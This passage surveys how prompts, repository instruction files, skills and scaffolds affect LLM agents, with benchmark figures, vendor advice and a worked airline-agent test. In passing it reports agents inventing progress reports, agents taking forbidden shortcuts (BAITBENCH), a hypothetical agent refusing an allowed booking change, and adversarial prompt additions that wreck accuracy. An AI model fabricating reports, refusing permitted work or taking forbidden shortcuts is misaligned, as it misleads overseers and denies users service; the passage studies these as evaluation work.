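Skills are the newest of these, and their number has grown quickly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million published skills, including some duplicates. The median instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests storing each lesson in its own file, with a one-line summary at the top. It also suggests that the agent record why a lesson mattered, leave out anything the repository already records, and delete notes that turn out to be wrong. These notes have to help with different tasks, whereas a lesson in Reflexion only has to help with the next attempt at the same task.

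### Repository instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files. It used 300 software issues from well-known projects, for which the agents wrote the files. It also used 138 issues from 12 less popular projects whose developers had already written their own.

Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. Developer-written files did significantly better than model-written ones (p = 0.038), but that result wouldn't hold after correcting for the four comparisons made. Stronger models didn't write better files.

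The model-written files raised costs by 20% and 23%, and the developer-written ones by about 19%. Most of the increase must come from what the agents did after reading the file. A typical developer-written file has 641 words, or roughly 850 tokens, so reading it at each of 45 steps costs less than a cent at the cached prices used earlier, while the cost per task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 15 cents.

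In the logs, agents with an instruction file ran more tests, searched more files and generated more reasoning tokens. They also followed instructions about tools, using the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Most instruction files contained an overview of the code, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner. An overview mostly repeats what an agent can easily find by listing directories.

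*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared coding agents given no context file, the whole file in the prompt, or notes they could open on demand. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with either the whole file or the notes. Codex passed 58.8% without a file, 56.9% with the whole file and 52.9% with the notes. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time, so the result rules out only very large effects.

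The individual failures are more informative than the averages. In one, the agent implemented the full optimization the task required but introduced a bug. In another, it renewed a login token after a request had failed, although the task required renewing it beforehand. Giving the agent facts about the repository would not have prevented either mistake.

One file did contain the useful fact that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per task. With the file in its prompt, it did so 2.44 times, and the average task took about 23% less time. These results come from only five tasks and an analysis that Khatri hadn't planned in advance, but it is easy to believe that an agent would run the full suite less often when it knows the suite is slow.

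Both experiments score only whether the code passes tests, so a file would get no credit for making an agent follow a team's naming rules, even though that may be why the team wrote it.

### Skills

The results for skills look much better. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and security. Each combination attempted each task three times with skills written by people and three times without. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

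That average probably overstates what a developer would gain by installing skills. The team rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and each task came with skills that suited it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes testing agents that must choose from whatever skills are installed and that carry memory from earlier work, because most existing evidence covers neither situation. The experiment by Li and colleagues also had no control with irrelevant text of the same length. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because, according to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), some tasks and skills changed between versions of the benchmark.

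These problems matter less for comparisons within the experiment. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, where models have seen far more training material. This helps explain why repository files had so little effect. A skill for analysing a scientific signal can contain a procedure the model doesn't know, while a repository file usually describes code that the agent is about to read.

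Short skills worked better than exhaustive ones. Compact and standard-length skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive added 0.7. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The two groups contain different tasks, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the success rate, usually because they prescribed a more complex procedure than the task needed.

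Agents did worse when they wrote their own skills before starting a task than when they had no skills. The loss was 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its developer's own scaffold. Human-written skills added 18 to 25 points in the same three settings. Some of the loss came from the procedure, because writing the skills took effort away from the task and the agent sometimes never opened them. Some of the skills also contained errors stated with confidence.

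The human-written skills transferred well, since the same files helped models from eight developers. It is unclear whether newer models need them less. In one scaffold, the gain fell from 11.1 points with Claude Opus 4.7 to 8.4 with Opus 4.8, but it rose from 16.8 with MiniMax M2.7 to 23.3 with MiniMax M3.

### Letting a program rewrite the prompt

The models in these experiments wrote files and skills that nobody tested before use. GEPA, a program that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, also has a model write the instructions, but it keeps a new version only if the score improves:

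1. **Run.** The program tries the current prompt on a few training tasks and saves the full logs.
2. **Diagnose.** A model reads the prompt, the logs, the scores and any error messages, and works out which instructions led to the failures.
3. **Rewrite.** The same model writes a new version of the prompt.
4. **Test.** The program runs the new version on the same few tasks. If the score improves, it also runs it on a separate validation set.
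5. **Keep.** The new version joins a pool, and the next round starts from one of the prompts in that pool.

In the last step, the program picks its starting prompt from those that are best on at least one validation task, favouring those that are best on many. It doesn't always start from the prompt with the highest average, because no small edit may improve that prompt. With Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks, this rule gained 12.4 points, while always starting from the highest average gained 6.1.

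In one example, the prompt tells a model to write the second of two searches for a question that needs several documents. The prompt began as one line listing the inputs and the output. The final version explains that the first search has already covered the original question, so the second should look for what is missing. For instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

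Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average from 45.2% to 54.9%, using about 3,900 runs per benchmark. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9% with 24,000 runs. The comparison didn't include a carefully written human prompt, which might have achieved much of GEPA's gain over a one-line prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested transfer, by giving GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3-8B. The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's scores.

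| Benchmark | Original prompt | Developed with GPT-4.1 mini | Developed with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 38.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| HoVer (checking claims against articles) | 46.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA (keeping private data from an outside model) | 78.6 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
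| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| Average | 53.0 | 65.2 | 62.0 |

About three quarters of the average gain transferred. The borrowed prompts gained about nine tenths as much as the ones developed for the model itself on the first three benchmarks, but less than a third as much on the other three. This is plausibly because the first three need a description of the job, such as what the second search is for, which is equally useful to any model. A mathematics problem already states the whole task, so the prompt can add little except advice that suits a particular model. The AIME result is very uncertain because that test has only 30 problems.

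Both models date from 2025, and the prompts moved from a weaker model to a stronger one. This provides little evidence about how well a prompt would transfer to a model trained a year later that behaves differently.

### How developers' advice changed

OpenAI's guides show how quickly advice about one company's models can change. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against chain-of-thought prompts for the o-series, the company's first reasoning models. These models already reason internally, so telling them to think step by step is unnecessary and sometimes worsens their performance.

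GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, let developers turn reasoning off. For that setting, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) again suggests telling the model to plan extensively before each tool call and to reflect on the results. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives similar advice for the same setting.

OpenAI warned developers against carrying every instruction from an older prompt over to GPT-5.5. It explained that older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed help staying on track, and that the same detail can make GPT-5.5 too mechanical or narrow the solutions it considers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI recommended starting again from the smallest prompt that does the job.

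OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that in a sample of internal coding runs, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% while cutting tokens by 41 to 66% and cost by 33 to 67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and doesn't give the number of runs or the prompts. It recommends removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions, but the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

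The latest advice, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, says that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models and can be more sensitive to instructions in skills and AGENTS.md files. A vague or conflicting line in a skill may make the model stop early, so OpenAI strongly recommends checking these files. It also suggests adding several new paragraphs of instructions, because the model may ask too many questions, delegate too little and run more tests than a small change needs.

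Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. For example, Anthropic replaced an instruction to write no code comments by default, and never more than one line, with an instruction to match the surrounding code. Anthropic also says that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output.

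Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still recommends a one-sentence role to set behaviour and tone. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* advises developers using its reasoning models to start with general instructions and a simple prompt. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lowering it can cause looping or worse answers. Many developers used to lower the temperature for reliability, so an old configuration file can make a newer model perform worse, just as an old instruction can.

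The three companies agree that developers should start small, but they publish little data to support this. Their advice about particular behaviours differs between models. For example, GPT-6 Astra may need encouragement to delegate, while Anthropic says Fable 5 delegates more readily than its predecessors. An instruction to use more workers might therefore improve GPT-6 Astra but make Fable 5 wasteful.

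### Two explanations

An old instruction may stop helping because the new model has been trained to do the same thing unprompted, in which case the instruction only wastes tokens. It may also conflict with another instruction or with something the new model has learned to do, which makes the agent worse. Experiments could distinguish the two cases for any given instruction.

| Experiment | If training absorbed the instruction | If the instruction conflicts with a learned habit |
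|---|---|---|
| Delete it with the old model | The score falls | The score falls |
| Delete it with the new model | The score stays the same | The score rises |
| Turn the habit off in the new model, then restore the instruction | It helps again | It stops doing harm and may help |

The first row is a necessary control. If deleting the instruction doesn't hurt the old model either, it probably never worked.

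OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.1 comes closest to the third experiment. OpenAI reports, without figures, that asking the model to plan is useful again when reasoning is off, although the weights are the same. This suggests that built-in reasoning does what the request used to do. Anthropic deleted most of Claude Code's prompt, as one would expect if training had taught the model those instructions, but it published no matching test on an older model. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a third-party article from Product Compass, reports from captured prompts that Claude Code still sent the full version to the smaller Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic apparently thinks those models need it.

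Absorption can't explain why scores would rise after instructions are deleted, as OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6, but conflicts might. GPT-5.6 is already more concise than its predecessor, so "Be concise" can make its answers too short. Repeating "ask first" can make it request approval for safe actions. Anthropic found requests to Claude that contained both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and an instruction not to add comments. An instruction to explain its internal reasoning in the reply can make Fable 5 refuse, after which the software may pass the request to an older model. The human-written examples that lowered Mathstral's score in the test by Pushkin and colleagues may be another such conflict.

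Extra text can also do harm without contradicting anything. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions to a prompt that would lower the score. After it added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME fell from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. GEPA was searching for the worst case, so an ordinary irrelevant line will usually do much less damage, but the example shows that a line's effect is hard to predict by reading it.

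Each explanation is probably right about different lines of the same prompt. A developer would need results for individual instructions to know which lines to delete, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published any.

### Instructions that a better model still needs

A more capable model can work out a good order of steps, but it still has to be given information such as a company's refund policy. OpenAI tells GPT-5.6 users to keep providing domain context, hard constraints, approval limits and success criteria, even though the model needs less guidance about process.

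The airline agent's prompt contains a fact (basic economy bookings can't change flights), a limit on what the agent may do (it must get the customer's confirmation before a cancellation), and a success criterion (a task is complete when the booking matches what the customer confirmed). None of these follows from general knowledge, and when Yao and colleagues removed the airline policy, performance fell far more for the stronger of their two models. The instruction "Think carefully before each step" is different because a model can learn to do this in training.

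Facts can also go out of date, but for reasons unrelated to the model. A warning that the test suite takes 20 minutes becomes harmful once someone makes the suite fast. It helps to record where each fact came from and who can confirm it.

Some instructions about behaviour are also worth keeping because they set a standard of evidence. On long runs, Anthropic tells Fable 5 to check each claim in a progress report against a tool result. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated invented reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. A later model may not need the instruction, so it is worth retesting when the model changes.

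### A migration procedure

1. **Run the new model with the old prompt.** Keep the reasoning setting the same if possible. This gives the score to beat.
2. **Strip the prompt.** Keep the task, the tool descriptions, the output format, and the facts, permissions and success criteria. Run the same tasks again.
3. **Restore one block at a time.** Read the failures first and start with the block most likely to prevent them.
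4. **Measure.** Record the success rate, forbidden actions, unnecessary questions, tokens and cost, with several runs per task.
5. **Keep or delete.** A block stays if it improves one of these enough to justify its cost.
6. **Test the final prompt on new tasks**, and compare it with the result of the first step.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends the reverse, removing one group of instructions at a time from a prompt that already works. This is safer for an agent in daily use, but it can mislead when two instructions have the same effect. If two lines both require the airline agent to confirm before cancelling, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a developer might conclude that neither is needed. Restoring blocks to a stripped prompt avoids this, because adding back the first of the two lines will change the agent's behaviour.

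The test tasks may need replacing too. Both agents in Khatri's experiment attempted 15 of the same tasks. On 6 of these, only one agent had mixed results, while the other always passed or always failed. A task that a model always passes can't show whether an instruction helps, so after a change of model, a developer should look for tasks on which the new model's results vary.

Tests can be wrong about which instructions are safe to delete. If a developer tests 12 useless blocks at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance that at least one will seem to matter. Deleting a rule that does matter is a more serious error. If a rule prevents a forbidden cancellation in one task out of 500, a test on 200 ordinary tasks has a 67% chance of containing no such case. Testing rules like this requires tasks written to provoke the violation. Where possible, the booking software should also enforce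 them, so that safety doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt.

Instructions often conflict between files rather than within one, so the developer should read the system prompt, repository file and skills together, as the model does. If the agent stops for no clear reason, OpenAI suggests asking it to name the skill file and quote the instruction that made it stop. The model's explanation may be wrong, but the developer can easily check it by deleting the quoted line and running the task again.

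If the scaffold sends some requests to a smaller or older model, that model needs its own test and perhaps its own prompt, because it may still depend on instructions that the new model can do without.

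## Testing whether a gain holds outside its benchmark

A method's gain can carry over to a different model but not to a different task. For example, the evidence for a method may come from multiple-choice questions, while an airline's customer-service agent has to handle long conversations with impatient customers. Before relying on a published gain, a developer should find out how the benchmark differs from the agent's real work and then test the method on that work.

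### Changes that a gain has to survive

The smallest change is a new subject, language or wording for the same kind of question. Li and colleagues, whose planner helped on programming but hurt on science questions, also had a second agent criticize and revise the first answer. With built-in reasoning off, revision raised accuracy by 4.9 points on programming, 5.0 on school science and 6.1 on hard arithmetic. It therefore carried over to new subjects much better than planning did, but with built-in reasoning on, it lowered accuracy on programming by 4.3 points. GEPA, the program that rewrites prompts, transferred less well. *p1* (2026) found that it improved results on IFBench, a test of following instructions, but not on AIME's competition mathematics.

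*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tests the effect of wording with stories about what characters know and believe, including new ones based on small changes that had made GPT-3 fail. Reasoning models handled such changes more consistently than other models. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved far fewer of Corrêa's planning tasks when random strings replaced the names.

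Moving from single questions to a conversation is a larger change, because the model has to work out what to ask. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, ran an agent system called OpenManus on Llama-4. On 862 hard medical questions, OpenManus raised accuracy from 23.2% to 30.3%. In simulated consultations, where the model had to question a patient before diagnosing, Llama-4 scored 51.4% alone and 48.1% with OpenManus, which used more than six times as many tokens. Adding a prompt for medical work and encouraging tool use raised the OpenManus score to 60.3%, which was still not significantly better than Llama-4 alone.

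Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) ran the consultations in *AgentClinic* and found that a model's score on written exam questions only weakly predicted its score in conversation. They also tested six additions, including step-by-step reasoning, reflection and a notebook the model kept from one patient to the next. Llama 3 70B improved by up to 92% in relative terms with the notebook, while GPT-3.5 did worse with all six.

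Some gains grow with the workload. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent given a whole batch of small clinical tasks, such as calculating a dose, with a coordinator that sends each task to its own worker. With five tasks, the workers scored 90.6% and the single agent 73.1%. With 80 tasks, the scores were 65.3% and 16.6%. For GPT-4.1-mini, both designs scored about 96% on five tasks, so a test of that size would have shown no benefit. The tasks were unrelated, and a simple program that gave a single agent one task at a time might have worked just as well, so the result is better evidence for short prompts than for using multiple agents.

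A gain can reverse when answers are hard to check. In *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025), chain-of-thought prompting raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about medical research from 80.6% to 83.3%. When the model had to write its own answers to questions from the same collection, the prompt lowered its score from 91.2 to 83.6. Another language model graded the written answers, so they may have been worse, or the grader may have marked them down for their form.

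Performance may drop most when real people use the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and a control group that mostly used internet search or their own knowledge did better. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the team read, the person's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but people often didn't include it in their answers. Simulated patients did better than real ones, so a test that used them would have missed much of the problem.

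These models are old, and the experiment didn't compare prompts. *UXBench* (2026) compared four system prompts on 1,000 user requests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and found negligible differences among them.

### How a benchmark gain can mislead

On a benchmark that models have nearly solved, a better method can score only slightly higher. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, compared models on all the questions in MedQA, a medical licensing exam, and on a hard subset. On the full set, o3-mini scored 93.0% and GPT-4o 88.2%, a gap of about 5 points. On the hard subset, they scored 52.9% and 32.2%, a gap of about 21 points.

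Hard subsets can also exaggerate gains. The team kept questions that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly. If a model got a question wrong by bad luck, the question was more likely to be selected, and the model will tend to do better on a second attempt with any method. A developer who builds a test set from an agent's failures should therefore rerun the baseline on those tasks before comparing other methods with it.

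Leaked test items cause a different problem, since a method can then score well by supplying answers. One scaffold for τ-bench included real test cases among its examples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the overlap was in the airline part of the benchmark, so the retail results may be unaffected. Models can also memorize published questions during training. To address this, De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories, and Shao and colleagues screened their questions for signs of memorization.

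Tuning on the test set is often easy to miss. Liu and colleagues tried limits of 1 to 20 reasoning steps on 20 MedQA consultations, chose five steps, and then reported accuracy on the complete set, apparently including those 20. This probably had little effect on their result, but choosing among many settings on so few cases is risky. At 50% accuracy, a score on 20 cases has a standard error of about 11 points. If ten equally good prompts have independent errors, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 1.5 standard errors above its true accuracy, which is about 17 points on 20 cases and 5 points on 200. Testing every prompt on the same cases reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it.

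Researchers can also choose which analysis to put first. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 14 points when runs that crashed because of a software fault counted as failures, and by 28 points when those runs were excluded. The abstract gives the 28-point gap, which would have looked just as convincing if the paper had reported nothing else. The gap was close to 14 points in a third analysis, which was limited to questions that every combination had completed at least once. Readers can compare these results because Starace registered his predictions in advance and published every version of the analysis, along with the predictions that failed.

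An automated judge may reward length, which could explain why the longer answers from Xiao and colleagues' expert roles scored higher for depth. Comparing answers of similar length would help to test this, and human ratings can also expose such a bias. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' ratings of reports on 110 cases to calibrate a judge, then tested models on 190 other cases. Even good judges can disagree. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often agents take forbidden shortcuts, one judge flagged 11.7% of runs on one type of task and another flagged 21.0%.

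### Evidence from medicine and tutoring

Most medical papers on teams of agents compare a team with a single language model. Zhu and colleagues also included conventional methods, meaning smaller models trained on examples of the task. The table shows the best result in each category. For questions, it gives the percentage answered correctly. For deaths, it gives the percent chance that a method ranks a patient who died as at higher risk than one who survived. For summaries, it gives the overlap with a reference text.

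| Task | Conventional | Single language model | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing-exam questions (MedQA) | 36.6 | 89.9 | 85.3 |
| Questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 70.4 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Questions about medical images (VQA-RAD) | 89.1 | 69.6 | 77.1 |
| Predicting deaths in hospital (MIMIC-IV) | 94.3 | 86.0 | 82.9 |
| Summaries for the public (Cochrane) | 42.2 | 35.6 | 34.3 |

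On text questions, the single model scored best with chain-of-thought prompting and a vote, and no team clearly beat that score. Each test had only 200 questions, so even the gap of almost five points on MedQA could be due to chance.

In predicting patient deaths, comparing a team only with single language models would miss a conventional model that scored higher. A team built on DeepSeek-V3 raised that model's score from 76.9 to 82.9, but GPT-4o scored 86.0 without a team, and a conventional model trained on hospital records scored 94.3. The conventional model had learned from the outcomes of earlier patients, which the team's prompts did not include.

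Teams did better at data analysis. On one set of 12 modelling tasks, the best team correctly solved 5 (41.7%) and the single model solved 1 (8.3%). The agents in the team could also run their code, while the single model only wrote it, so the gain may have come from external feedback rather than from teamwork.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared three kinds of team with a single model on three tasks, using four models. Teams had the higher task score in 23 of 36 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, teams would win at least 23 about 7% of the time. The researchers also checked the written reasoning for false, unsupported or contradictory claims. The rate of such claims clearly rose in eight comparisons and clearly fell in four, all four with GPT-5.4-mini. A team could therefore give more correct answers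 and still be worse for a doctor who relies on its explanations.

Shao and colleagues concluded, more favourably, that teams add to the benefit of reasoning models. On their hard questions, o3-mini scored 27.8% alone and about 35% with MDAgents, which adapts the team to the difficulty of the question. But o3-mini scored about 33% when simply asked to reason step by step, and with the other three models MDAgents scored 2.0 to 2.5 points below step-by-step prompting. More than half of o3-mini's gain from step-by-step prompting came from one of the nine question sets, where its score rose from 15.0% to 40.3%. A jump that large may reflect a problem with the baseline on that set.

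Results from tutoring are more encouraging. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) describes a tool that suggests replies to tutors during live online lessons, using guidance based on how expert teachers think. In a randomized controlled trial, it significantly improved the quality of tutoring, particularly among less experienced tutors. Unlike most of the medical systems, it supplied expertise that the weaker tutors lacked, and it let tutors choose or edit a suggestion before sending it, so they could stop a bad one from reaching the student.

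### The same model in different scaffolds

Commercial coding scaffolds combine many of the methods described so far, and their developers tune them for their own models. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tested whether this tuning matters on METR's own tasks. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's Triframe, where agents propose several actions before each step and others rate them.

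METR repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each commercial scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was significant. To check for unfair conditions, METR also rescored some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks, and it gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result. Some failures suggested that the commercial scaffolds were designed for conversation. Codex, for example, ended many runs by offering more help, although no user was present.

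Claude Code looks better on SWE-bench Pro, where Opus 4.5 solved 55.4% of the software tasks in Claude Code and 45.9% in a standard scaffold, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). This doesn't contradict METR's result, because the tasks and the simpler scaffold were both different, but neither result would have been enough to predict the other.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models and three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3%. These percentages make the effects sound smaller than they are, because the outcome of a single run varies so much. If two scaffolds solved 47.5% and 52.5% of tasks, that five-point gap would explain only 0.25% of the variation. The scaffold affected token use more clearly. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in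 one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

Small comparisons can be very noisy. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate on 15 retail tasks from 66.7% to 40.0%, but also that rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its rate from 73.3% to 86.7%. Starace subtracts the worst of three scaffolds' scores from the best, which almost always gives a positive number even if the scaffolds are equally good, so his gaps of 4 to 6 points for GPT-5.5 are weak evidence of a real effect. His ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two.

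How much scaffolds agree on which models are best depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured agreement of 0.85 on a benchmark for reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on one for web tasks, where 1 means that every scaffold ranks the models the same way. Similar scores can also come from different behaviour. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.6 read its answer from a figure in 3% of runs with Claude Code and in 31% with another scaffold. A developer should therefore compare scaffolds, including their cost, on the tasks the agent will do.

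### Why safety evaluators care about prompts

Safety evaluators test whether a model could do something dangerous, such as automate AI research. If the prompt or scaffold is poor, the model may fail at tasks that a determined user could get it to do. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. Starace cites an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of software issues with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. A developer who relied on the first figure might have released the model with too few safeguards.

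A measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and evaluators can't easily tell how much higher the true limit is. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its assessment partly on what OpenAI told it about expected capabilities and elicitation. That is sensible because the developer knows the model best, but it makes the conclusion depend on the company being evaluated. Comparing its standard scaffolds with Codex and Claude Code gives METR some evidence of its own that those scaffolds aren't lowering models' scores.

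Someone deciding whether to buy or use a model risks overestimating how well it will perform for them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that companies' own scores on software tasks exceed the best open-source results by about 2 to 4%, and attributes the gap to choices such as prompt design and running several attempts. But according to *How to Ask the AI* (2026), about 44% of experienced users prefer simple, direct prompts, and only about 20% use advanced ones. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities should report the best result that serious effort can produce, but a company estimating what customers will get should test with the prompts that customers write.

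### A transfer test from start to finish

Suppose the airline wants its agent to write down the fare rule, the time of purchase and the insurance status before changing a booking, as suggested earlier. Published results for similar methods look good, but they come from other tasks.

The developer draws 800 conversations at random from recent months. Using only complaints would select cases where the old agent failed, perhaps by bad luck, which would make any new method look better. Each test starts just before the old agent first tried to change the booking, with a copy of the database restored to that moment, so the developer doesn't have to simulate the customer's earlier messages. Two experienced employees decide what the agent should do next. If they disagree because the policy has a gap, the developer sends the question to whoever writes the policy and replaces the case.

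The oldest 200 conversations are for writing and adjusting the check. Nobody opens the other 600 until the prompt, model version, tools and token limit are fixed. The old agent gets a higher reasoning setting that uses about as many tokens as the check, so that any gain from the check isn't just due to extra computation.

Next, the developer works out the smallest gain worth having. Suppose the check adds 20 cents to each conversation, 3 for tokens and 17 for staff time spent on maintenance, and a wrong decision costs $5 to fix. The check must then prevent at least one error per 25 conversations, a gain of 4 percentage points. If the two agents disagree on 12% of cases, the earlier formula for paired comparisons requires about 580 cases to detect that gain, so 600 are enough.

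Both agents then attempt all 600 cases, with these results:

| | Old agent right | Old agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New agent right** | 459 | 51 |
| **New agent wrong** | 21 | 69 |

The success rate rises from 80% to 85%. A split of 51 to 21 is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the check almost certainly helps. The gain is probably large enough to justify the check, but its 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to 7.7 points, so the test doesn't rule out a gain below 4 points.

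The developer reads all 21 cases that only the new agent failed. Suppose that in nine of them it refused an allowed change because the insurance field was empty, which in this database means the customer declined insurance. One sentence in the prompt could fix that. But adding it turns the 600 cases into tuning data, so the developer needs to score the revised prompt on new conversations. The developer should also read some of the 51 cases that only the new agent passed, in case the old agent made the right decision in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

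Recorded conversations can't show how customers will react to the new agent's replies. The last stage is therefore a live trial in which the developer assigns customers at random to the old or new agent, and an employee approves every change to a booking. The developer compares the two agents on correct outcomes, repeat calls and the time each customer spends.

After a model update, the developer runs the new model on recent conversations with and without the check. Suppose the model succeeds in 91% of cases without the check and 91.5% with it. The agent is better than before the update, but the airline should remove the check because it adds only half a point and needs to add four to justify keeping it.
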